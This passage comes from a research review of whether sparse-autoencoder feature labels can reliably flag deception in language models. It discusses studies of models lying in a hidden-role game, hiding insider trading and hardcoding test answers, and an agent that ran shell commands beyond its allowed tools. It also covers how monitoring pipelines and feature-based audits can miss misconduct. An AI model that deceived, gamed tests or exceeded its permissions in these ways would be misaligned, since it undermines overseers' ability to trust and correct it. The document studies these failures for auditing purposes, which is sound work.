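A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the pipeline changes. A value near 0 means that a feature's score under one set-up barely predicts its score under another. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor. The table gives the value for Pythia first, then for Apertus.

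| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of firing passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Paraphrase of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Individual features' scores changed substantially when new passages were drawn from the same corpus. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, so reporting only means can hide the instability of individual features' scores.

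Some of the difference in scores between corpora may reflect real specialisation, since a label for a feature about alibis in novels should score badly on program code. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, two broad text collections that van der Ben and colleagues consider similar, and specialisation explains that poorly. Simulation and detection scores hardly changed when a label's wording changed but its meaning didn't, while fuzzing scores changed a lot. Fuzzing scores also agreed best with human raters, so agreement with people on average does not guarantee a stable score for one feature.

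The study covers one layer in each model, one scorer and at most a few hundred features per condition. Van der Ben and colleagues stress that they tested whether the scores are consistent, not whether they capture interpretability, so even a perfectly repeatable score could measure something else.

### Good scores from models that learned nothing

Running the pipeline on untrained models helps show what the scores measure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the labels for 100 features from each SAE.

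The fuzzing results for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance in a control condition that gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared, so the high scores were not simply the result of the scorer accepting everything.

Features in a random network probably score well because a given word still enters the network as the same vector every time. An SAE can find a feature that fires on the word "letter", the explainer can label it "the word 'letter'", and the scorer can then easily predict when it fires. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens. In trained models, features fired on more tokens in the later layers, as one would expect if they had become more abstract. The average scores did not reflect this difference.

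The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smaller Pythia models, and the study tested no other model family. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and a random network is unlikely to have a feature for alibis. But their result means that a high average score does not prove that an SAE has uncovered what a model learned. It also suggests that a goal-relevant label could score well even if its feature responds only to particular words. For example, a feature that fires only on the words "lie" and "lied" could get the label "deception", and the scorer would easily predict its activations on passages that contain those words.

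### When explainers and scorers agree

Without a correct label to check against, some researchers measure agreement between labels. Kim and colleagues modeled their diagnostic tool, DECODE, on research in which several people independently code the same interviews. Each feature has labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). The software splits the labels into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings and calculates a consensus score. The score is 1 when every phrase belongs to a group that includes phrases from all three explainers.

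Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this consensus "may reflect shared biases", so they add detection, fuzzing and a third test as checks. The third test compares embeddings of the label and the passages, without a scorer. Llama is the scorer for the other two, and it is also one of the explainers. Kim and colleagues argue that yes-or-no questions give a model less room to favour its own wording than an open request for a grade.

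They do not say where shared biases would come from, but training text is a plausible source. The three explainers probably learned from many of the same web pages and books, in which people often sum up a scene like Edmund's as "deception". Suppose that each explainer chooses too grand a word for 20% of features. If their mistakes were independent, all three would make one on only 0.8% of features (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and agreement would be strong evidence. If they had all learned the same habit, they would make mistakes on the same 20%, and the second and third labels would add nothing to the first. The actual overlap is presumably somewhere in between, as with the correlation *ρ* between methods.

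A scorer that shares the explainer's habit will also accept Edmund's passage as "deception". Scoring can still catch a label that picks out the wrong passages, because it compares the scorer's answers with the feature's activations, but it doesn't check the choice of words in the same way.

Results from DECODE also show that labels people would reject can score well. Kim and colleagues compared their experts with a baseline that sorted features using only scores and fixed thresholds. Of the features whose examples had no coherent pattern, the baseline classified 58% as well explained and correctly identified only 10%, while individual experts identified between 67% and 87%. But the experts were worse at recognising good labels, so their overall results were only slightly better than the baseline's. Both were graded against one researcher's judgments of 233 features. The researcher had consulted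 a language model's reasoning before making those judgments, so they were not fully independent of a machine reader.

Shared wording can also influence a person, as it did the expert who looked for "missing". For feature 582, another expert took the phrase "careful examination of records" from the grouped labels, then found several passages that didn't match it.

### Testing a feature without a label

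Another option is to drop the label and test whether a reader can recognise the feature's pattern from examples. Paulo and Belrose (2025) propose two such tests in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* and try them on SAEs for a small model, SmolLM2 135M.

In intruder detection, the reader sees five short passages and has to pick the one on which the feature does not fire. The feature fires on the other four at similar strength. Highlights mark the tokens where it fires, and random tokens in the fifth passage. Guessing is right 20% of the time. For feature 7,301, the reader might see four alibis and a customs notice, and would not need to name what the alibis have in common to pick out the notice.

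Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features and were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest passages. They scored above 80% on a third of the features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

In another version of the task, the feature fired on all five passages, but at a different strength on one. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. Passages that activate the same feature strongly and weakly can therefore look like different kinds of text, so a label written from the strongest passages may not fit the weak ones.

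Example embedding needs no large language model. A small model turns each passage into a vector that summarises its meaning, and the test checks whether a new firing passage *q* is closer to the other firing passages than to silent ones:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\,\cos(q,\ \text{firing passages}) - \text{mean}\,\cos(q,\ \text{silent passages})$$

The test then repeats the calculation for a new passage on which the feature does not fire. The method is fast, but its scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human results on intruder detection. Paulo and Belrose also used it to tell a feature's stronger activations from its weaker ones. Most AUROCs on that task were close to 0.5, and only comparisons involving the strongest tenth reached 0.64 to 0.70. They suspect that the text around the firing tokens is similar at every strength, and that the highlighted tokens themselves have little effect on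 the small model.

Neither test uses an explainer, so an explainer's grand wording cannot affect the result. Intruder detection still relies on a reader of text, and machine readers may share habits. In the study, the larger language models' results correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another and at 0.77 to 0.84 with the human results. Shared habits could explain the difference, but the human results also rest on far fewer trials, and this extra noise would lower the correlations by itself. A good result on either test means that the feature has a recognisable pattern, but doesn't show that the label on Neuronpedia describes it.

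### What to report beside a score

Chen proposes a standard that an auditor can apply to any label's published score. The auditor repeats the test with a shuffled label and with the best rule that ignores labels, then reports all three results. The score counts as evidence about the label only if it beats the rule and shuffling lowers it to the rule's level or below. Jev's score of 0.331 meets this standard, since the shuffled label scores 0.013 and the rule scores 0.015. The 0.838 from Neuronpedia's stored runs fails because rules that ignore the label reach 0.979 and 0.969 on the rebuilt marks.

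Current studies often give other comparisons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model designed to have easily interpreted neurons. GPT-4o mini labelled 100 of them and scored its own labels by detection, averaging 0.866 accuracy. The results table compares this with 0.500 for guessing and 0.667 for the best of three conventional models. This comparison is useful because all the models went through the same pipeline. But the table has no row for shuffled labels or for an untrained copy of the model, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.866 depends on the labels and how much on what the neurons learned.

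For a single goal-relevant feature, the auditor should also repeat the test on several draws of passages, because one draw is weak evidence. Even then, a shuffled label is easy to outscore. If the replacement for "deception" is a label about semicolons, almost any phrase to do with dialogue will score higher. A more demanding test would compare "deception" with a plainer label for the same passages, such as "denials in dialogue". If the plainer label scores as well, the score is no reason to prefer the more alarming one.

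## Choosing features that bear on a model's goals

A label's score applies to a single feature, but an auditor has to pick that feature out of tens of thousands before citing it as evidence. The selection method limits what the audit can find, and it can introduce text into the audit before anyone looks at an activation.

The simplest way to choose features is to search their labels for words such as "deception". Any errors in the labels carry over to the results, which also depend on the auditor's choice of search terms. A search for "deception" would return feature 7,301, which an explainer labelled from scenes in novels, but would miss a feature that fires whenever a model misreports its own work if the explainer had labelled it "status updates".

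Auditors can also choose features without their labels. They collect pairs of texts that differ mainly in whether they contain the concept, run them through the model, and look for features that fire more on one side. If *A* is the set of texts with the concept and *B* the set without it, feature *i* gets the score

$$d_i = \text{mean of } f_i \text{ over } A \;-\; \text{mean of } f_i \text{ over } B$$

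In an invented pair, an agent sees two tests fail, then reports either "two tests failed" or "all tests passed". Whoever writes the pairs decides what counts as deception, and any other difference between the true and false reports will also affect the ranking. If the false reports are more cheerful, features for cheerfulness will score well.

The third method applies the same subtraction to the model's own responses, grouped by the model's behavior. It doesn't require anyone to write examples of deception, but a person or program must still read and sort the responses, and the groups may differ in topic as well as behavior. With both contrast methods, auditors usually look up the label of the feature they select, so the explainer's wording still ends up in the report.

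### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried both label search and group differences. The four independent researchers had no computing budget and call their findings preliminary.

The scenario is adapted from the party game Secret Hitler. The model reads an invented transcript of five rounds and the start of a sixth. It plays the Fascist Leader and wins if the other players elect it president. Two of them demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win.

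All 38 models that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested lied at least once, as did all six that played a version about snails and slugs. Even a model that lies in only a tenth of its games has a 65% chance of lying at least once in ten. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 games, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied every time. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, which the researchers considered too few for error bars, and they lost some records when a hosting service closed. They also acknowledge that they can't make claims about spontaneous lying, because they instructed the models to win. This matters less for testing a lie detector, because the prompt assigns the model's role and the model's speech plainly contradicts it.

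### Labelled features during the lies

To look inside a model during these lies, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They searched the labels of an SAE with about 16,000 features for "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood".

Most of the features they found did not activate during most of the lies. These included features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". The same features did not activate on selected examples from an earlier study, in which a model acting as a stockbroker hides its insider trading from its managers. Only feature 5665 activated reliably. It is labelled "secrecy in interactions" in the main text and "secrecy in relationships" in an appendix.

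The study reports no activation strengths and no comparison with honest games. The game's rules describe hidden roles and secret loyalties, so feature 5665 might fire just as reliably when a player tells the truth.

The other features' failure to fire is also hard to interpret. The prompt mentions deception and lying repeatedly, so a feature for text about deception should have fired on the rules. If the researchers looked only at the model's speech, though, they should expect such a feature not to fire, because a candidate who claims to be a Liberal doesn't use words about deceit. A feature for misinformation in the news has little reason to fire on a party game. The stockbroker examples involve lying to a manager, which is not a legitimate move in a game. This counts against the argument that the features were correct not to fire because bluffing in a game isn't real deception.

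### Turning the features up and down

DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop the lies by steering. They used Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE and a control panel from the company Goodfire. They describe a setting of −1 as suppressing a feature completely and +1 as maximising it. They hand-picked more than 100 features with labels related to deception, lying, scheming, concealment and identity, and adjusted them while the model played the snail version.

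The model kept claiming to be a snail. With "tactical deception and misdirection methods" it lied at both extremes. With "deceptive or manipulative tricks" it lied at −1 and became incoherent at +1. Turning down "bananas and banana-related concepts" as a check on the method did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

So the controls worked for at least one topic. However, keeping a word out of a text is easier than changing a decision, and the banana feature was presumably active when it was suppressed. If the deception features were already inactive during the lies, as they mostly were in Gemma, suppressing them would have changed nothing. The study doesn't report whether these features were active in Llama.

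An appendix lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the model's text became badly incoherent.
- Maximising "articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess, in the style of a public apology.
- Maximising "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

The confession counts most against searching by label, because nobody looking for a deception feature would try one labeled as relating to articles and linking words. DeLeeuw and colleagues raise the possibility that lying and playing the game depend on the same features. If so, some of the settings that made the model's output incoherent may have targeted the right feature.

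### Separating trades without labels

For the third method, DeLeeuw and colleagues switched to an insider-trading scenario. They assembled 149 prompts from phrases in the stockbroker study and ran them through a compressed version of the 70B Llama model. They used rules to sort the responses into those that executed the trade ("engagement"), those that found a trade but did not execute it, and refusals, which were the majority. Then they ranked about 65,000 features by the absolute difference between each feature's mean activation for engagement and for refusal. They did this with one SAE for the 70B model and another for an 8B model.

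In two-dimensional plots of the activations, engagement and refusal formed visibly separate clusters with both SAEs. For the 8B model, the study lists these features among the most discriminating:

- "Quantity fields in structured data"
- "Securities market regulation"
- "Financial trading transactions"
- "Trade execution code patterns"

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that such features capture "meaningful ethical decision-making patterns". But all four labels concern finance or the format of an order, and there is a simpler explanation for them. If the activations came from the responses, the features may reflect that an executed order contains a quantity and a refusal usually doesn't. If they came from the prompts, the features may show which stock phrases a prompt contained, and some phrases may have led to more trades. In either case, the groups differ in whether the model traded, not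 necessarily in whether it lied. In the original stockbroker study, the lie came later, in the report to the managers.

The study's top features could also be chance results. With 65,000 features, about 650 would pass a test at the 1% level even if none were related to the model's choices. The study did not check its top features on new prompts.

The result for the 8B model raises a further doubt, because the published breakdown of responses describes the 70B model. If the researchers gave those same texts to the 8B model, it could separate them just by reading, without having made any of the decisions, and the result would come entirely from the text channel.

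### Wrong labels or features never found

DeLeeuw and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure of the deception features. The labels may be wrong, in which case a feature that tracks lying may exist under a different label. Or the SAE may not have captured the mechanism of lying, in which case relabelling will not help.

The confession weakly supports the first explanation, since a feature with an irrelevant label changed the behaviour while features labelled for deception did not. But the feature had this effect only at the maximum setting, and a formal, apologetic style could produce a confession even if the feature did not track honesty in ordinary use.

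*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) bears on the second explanation. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell lies from honest answers. In Gemma 2 27B, probes on Gemma Scope features performed about as well as probes on the original activations, so the SAE doesn't seem to discard much of what a probe can use. The SAE may still lack a single deception feature, because a probe can combine weak signals from thousands of features, none of which would be accurately labeled "deception".

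Equal performance is also a modest achievement if neither probe is good. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on the original activations of another model, Mistral Small 3.1, using kinds of lies that differed from the training examples. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 for guessing) of their standard linear probe at the deeper of two layers.

| Kind of lie | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.84 |
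| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 |
| Choosing an answer it believes false, in a harmful context | 0.31 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 |

At 0.13, the probe usually rated the honest answer as the more deceptive one. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of lie, on activations from a follow-up question about whether the answer had been deceptive, the values rose to between 0.82 and 1.00. The activations therefore differ between each kind of lie and honest answers, but apparently not in the same way each time. A third possible explanation for the silent features, then, is that no single internal pattern corresponds to the English word "deception". If so, a search for the deception feature could fail even with accurate labels and a good SAE.

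The secret-role game could help separate these explanations. Researchers could keep the transcript and change only the assigned role, so that "I am a Liberal" is true in half the games and false in the other. They would rank all the features by the difference between the two halves, then test the top-ranked ones on new games. If a feature still separated true claims from false ones but had a label about something else, the problem would be the label. If no feature separated them but a probe on the original activations did, the SAE would have failed to capture the distinction. Researchers would also need games in which the Fascist Leader confesses; otherwise, they might find only a feature for the words "Fascist Leader".

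DeLeeuw and colleagues used label search for the game and group differences only for insider trading. Because the method and the task changed together, their results can't show which change explains why the labels failed and the unlabelled activations succeeded.

### Monitoring Claude's training transcripts

Anthropic selected features for Claude Mythos Preview mainly by contrasting pairs of texts. The system card describes a pipeline that monitored the model during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant:

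1. An automated system builds pairs of texts for a fixed list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, distress and awareness of being tested.
2. Researchers use the pairs to find matching SAE features, and add others that they noticed while studying individual transcripts.
3. The pipeline samples training transcripts and records each feature's highest activation on each one.
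4. It flags a transcript if that value is in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
5. Claude sorts the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the pipeline drops clusters in which the feature fired for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction.
6. The pipeline filters the rest for notable or concerning behaviour, and people review the worst clusters.

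Anthropic describes another episode, in which the model had a task to do in a web browser. It decided its tools were insufficient, opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands. Features labelled "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" fired as it did so.

A flag by itself is weak evidence of misconduct. By construction, each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts, regardless of how the model behaves. If an auditor monitors 50 features and they fire independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts will receive at least one flag. Longer transcripts are also more likely to be flagged, because each feature has more chances to reach a high value. Finding misconduct therefore depends mostly on the later steps, which involve reading text.

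The filter is necessary because the features also fire on fiction such as spy novels, which would otherwise take up the reviewers' time. But it relies on another Claude model to read each transcript and decide why a feature fired and whether the conduct is concerning. The reviewers therefore see only episodes in which the feature and the text agree, and some of that agreement comes from the selection. Suppose the features flag 1,000 transcripts, and 50 of them contain conduct that looks bad to a reader. After filtering, all 50 show an alarming feature next to alarming conduct, and they would do so even if the features had fired at random.

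A fair comparison would put 1,000 unflagged transcripts through the same filter. Finding 5 with bad conduct would mean the features had made the search ten times as efficient, while finding 50 would mean they had contributed nothing. Anthropic publishes neither this comparison nor the number of transcripts each step removed. It presents the episodes as case studies and as evidence that the method can be useful, and they support that more limited claim.

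The filter can also make the pipeline miss the cases where activations are most valuable, when a transcript looks innocent but the model is doing something wrong. A reader that sees only innocent text is likely to attribute the flag to an uninteresting cause and drop the cluster. Anthropic could estimate how often this happens by having people review a random sample of discarded clusters along with the surrounding evidence.

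Anthropic still interprets features by their meaning in other parts of the system card. For its steering experiments on destructive actions, it chose SAE features it expected to be relevant "based on their interpretations".

### Audits with a known answer

Nobody knows which relevant features these studies overlooked, because nobody has a complete list of what the models were doing. Researchers can get around this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it.

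In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting its reward signal and to conceal that objective. Human teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, with SAE features among their tools. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that an audit can succeed against a model trained to hide something. It does not show how much the SAE contributed, because the teams could also learn from other evidence, and four teams are too few to compare tools.

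Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of flattering the user. They planted each behaviour in two ways and, for each, used two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one other tool in each condition. It made ten guesses at the behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

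The SAE tool collected features on 50 general prompts and kept the 50 strongest at each token. Haiku then removed features marked as low-level or syntactic, and dropped tokens whose remaining features didn't share a theme, before the agent saw the results. The tool therefore selected features first by activation and then by a language model's reading of their labels. A filter like this would probably have removed "articles and linking words in formal declarations", the feature that made the same base model confess in the secret-role game.

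With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The SAE tool added little for any type of model. With the best tool, which used only text, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs. A helper model wrote many varied openings, the audited model continued them as plain text outside its chat format, and the agent read the results. With two similar tools, the agent succeeded in 53.2% and 51.6% of runs.

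The SAE did help the agent catch one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent caught it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, after labels about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. Two of the text-only tools caught the same model in 15 of 16 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues had also tuned their tools on twelve models including this one, so the SAE may be less effective on a new model.

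Sometimes the agent didn't follow up on useful labels. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE turned up a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might get more from the same labels.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled more tightly what an auditor could learn from text. They trained 720 small Gemma models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, given ten facts such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on. Some models also learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain their decisions. An auditing agent saw ten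 of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict further decisions.

Their reasoning gives a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let *Y* be the model's next decision, *W* the tool's output, and *T* all the text available to the auditor, including the new question. For an ideal auditor, the gain in accuracy satisfies

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}(T, W) - \mathrm{Acc}(T) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid T)}$$

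*I* is the information that *W* carries about the decision beyond what is already in the text. If a feature's label only restates the text, *I* is zero and even a perfect auditor gains nothing from it. But if a real auditor gains nothing, *I* may still be above zero, because the auditor may have failed to use the information.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave false explanations or none, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but labelled Gemma Scope features gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the fact that readouts from the non-gradient methods varied mainly with which facts were in the question and what their values were, whether or not the model's rule used them. For example, an auditor who sees a feature fire on "logging: off" learns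 only something that is already in the question.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method. The originals had kept only about 86% of the base model's score for chat quality, and the retrained models recovered much of the loss. The models whose general abilities improved most also became easier to audit with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations directly into words. This finding concerns the logit lens, so it doesn't overturn the result for SAE labels, but damage to the models may explain some of the failures in *Pando*. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also points out that it is unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

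## Testing a label on new wordings and on conduct

A label is also a prediction of when its feature will fire, so researchers can test it without planting anything in a model. A feature correctly labeled "deception" should fire whenever deception is present, however the text words it, and should not fire when a text merely contains words such as "lie" and "fraud". Detection and fuzzing scores measure little of this, because their test passages usually come from the same corpus as the passages used to write the label.

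### One language in two alphabets

Serbian is convenient for testing whether a feature follows meaning because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 English sentences from news, instructional and travel texts, with professional translations into Serbian and Russian. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each sentence, and native speakers corrected the faulty paraphrases. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length, ran all the texts through Google's Gemma 3 27B, and recorded which SAE features fired on each text's last token.

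To compare two texts, Karne divided the number of features that fired on both by the number that fired on either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two texts activate 20 features each and share 11, *J* is 11/29, or about 0.38. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase differ in language, alphabet and wording, yet their overlap averaged 0.39 across the model's layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The same Serbian sentence written in two alphabets had an overlap of 0.73. Many features therefore seem to respond to meaning.

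Karne then tested the labels of features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. The test included only features whose Neuronpedia labels named a topic instead of a spelling or a language. If such a label is accurate, the feature should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often the features failed to do so.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
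|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed the two Serbian versions an average of 30.1% of the time, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. At layer 16, the ratio was only 1.4. The Serbian versions contain the same words in different scripts, but at layer 53 the features missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text a model saw most in training. Russian makes up 6% to 7% of pages in a large web crawl, and Serbian less than 0.3%.

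The fourfold gap is an upper bound. A feature had to fire on the English original to enter the test, which favours the English paraphrase. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem, because neither Serbian version was used in the selection. A miss means only that the feature didn't fire on the last token. It may have fired earlier, for example on the skier's name.

Karne also inspected 60 misses by hand. The label fitted the feature's strongest passages at least partly in 92% of these cases, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58%. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for a reason not covered by the label. The miss rates therefore combine features that fail to fire on their concept with labels that name the wrong concept, and both mislead an auditor who relies on the label.

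The 300 sentences cover subjects such as travel, science and sport, and none was chosen for its relevance to a model's goals. The study mentions a "deception" feature only as a hypothetical. For an audit in English, the 7% to 15% for English paraphrases is the more relevant figure. It is probably optimistic, since an agent's log of commands differs from a scene in a novel much more than a paraphrase differs from its original.

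### Texts like the feature's own examples

Leaving out the label makes it possible to test the feature alone. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to those that already activate it. They measure it in four steps:

1. Collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires, ten of them the strongest.
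2. Show them to GPT-4.1 mini, without a label, and ask for new passages with the same shared traits.
3. Run ten of the new passages through the model and its SAE.
4. Count the share on which the feature fires.

In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the tested features did well. But of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages caused the failures, human annotators compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing which texts were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of a set of genuine activating passages, so most of the failures come from the features rather than the passages.

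Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. In early trials, Tian and colleagues also added automated labels to the prompt, and the resulting passages activated the features less often. They attributed this to the labels being too general.

A low sensitivity score counts against a feature, but a high score is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4.1 mini keeps whatever the examples share, including their vocabulary, so a feature that fires only on the word "lied" could score a perfect 1. The researchers also excluded features that often stopped firing when a passage was cut to about 20 tokens, which removed 51% of the features in the smallest Gemma SAE and 79% in the largest. This filter would probably have removed a feature that tracks false reports, because such a feature would need the earlier part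 of a transcript, where the truth appears.

### When a narrower feature takes over

Feature absorption, described in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), causes some misses. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seems to fire on words that start with S. It doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can identify that word's first letter. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", fires instead.

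The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction *s* and "short" as a direction *w*, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. On the word "short", its activations contain *s* + *w*. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs this exactly, with two activations of 1, which total 2. A single feature whose decoder column points along *s* + *w* also reconstructs it exactly, with one activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The general "starts with S" feature then fires on other S-words but not on "short".

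To confirm that feature 1085 had taken over encoding the first letter of "short", Chanin and colleagues set the feature to zero on that word. This affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature's decoder column.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and found more in larger and sparser SAEs. Absorption may therefore explain part of the fall in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a measure of absorption and describes how a feature might fire on 95% of words starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

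Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most when people need a feature to track every instance of a behaviour such as deception. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for deception and a narrower one for invented test results. Inventing a test result is always deceptive, so training could leave the general feature inactive in exactly those cases, and an auditor who monitors only that feature would miss a coding agent making up its results. Absorption might also explain why the deception features did not fire during most of the lies in the secret-role game. The paper's absorption experiments concern spelling, so both applications to deception are guesses. An auditor can check for absorption by looking for other features that fire consistently on the missed transcripts.

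### Words without the concept

A feature can also fail by firing on vocabulary alone. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in features that seem to represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features that best separated worked solutions from ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, including small effects. In the main results, the share with a large effect ranged from 23% to 66%.

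Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that inserted words had not activated. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning in ways that might not activate it. None of the 248 passed. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down". The test is severe, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also gave the final verdict. The results don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features, and they aren't direct evidence about deception.

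It does offer a reason to expect the same problem there. Reasoning takes many forms, but the same words recur alongside it. For example, a recurring word might add 0.5 along one direction. The reasoning might have a total length of 1 but be spread evenly over 100 orthogonal directions, so that it adds only 0.1 along each. If the sparsity penalty subtracts 0.2 from every activation and sets any negative result to zero, the word's activation is 0.3 and the reasoning's are all zero. Ma and colleagues use this model to motivate their experiments, and trained SAEs may not behave so simply. But deceptive conduct is at least as varied as reasoning, and words such as "secret" and "lie" recur just as regularly.

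Probes have a similar weakness. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence for claims about misaligned models, reports that deception probes often fire on honest texts that only look deceptive, such as sarcasm and recitals.

### Crossing words with conduct

Auditors can separate the two influences by varying them independently. In a hypothetical experiment, a coding agent runs a program's tests and then reports "All tests passed." In half of the transcripts, the program detects fraud, so its files contain many words like "fake" and "deceive". In the other half, the program is a calendar. For each program, half of the transcripts have a log showing that every test passed, and the rest have a log showing that two tests failed. The table gives the share of transcripts in which a feature labelled "deception" fires during the report.

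| | Report false | Report true |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud program (words present) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Calendar (words absent) | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The average effect of each influence is the difference it makes, averaged over the two levels of the other:

$$\text{words} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(0.80 - 0.15) + (0.70 - 0.05)] = 0.65$$

$$\text{conduct} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(0.80 - 0.70) + (0.15 - 0.05)] = 0.10$$

This feature mostly detects vocabulary. An auditor who compared only false reports about the fraud program with true reports about the calendar would see rates of 0.80 and 0.05, and would probably think the label was excellent. Contrasting pairs of texts can produce this comparison if the deceptive texts also contain that vocabulary. Another feature might have rates of 0.80 and 0.10 in the top row and 0.75 and 0.05 in the bottom row. The difference between the same two corners is 0.75, but the effect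 of words is now 0.05 and the effect of conduct is 0.70.

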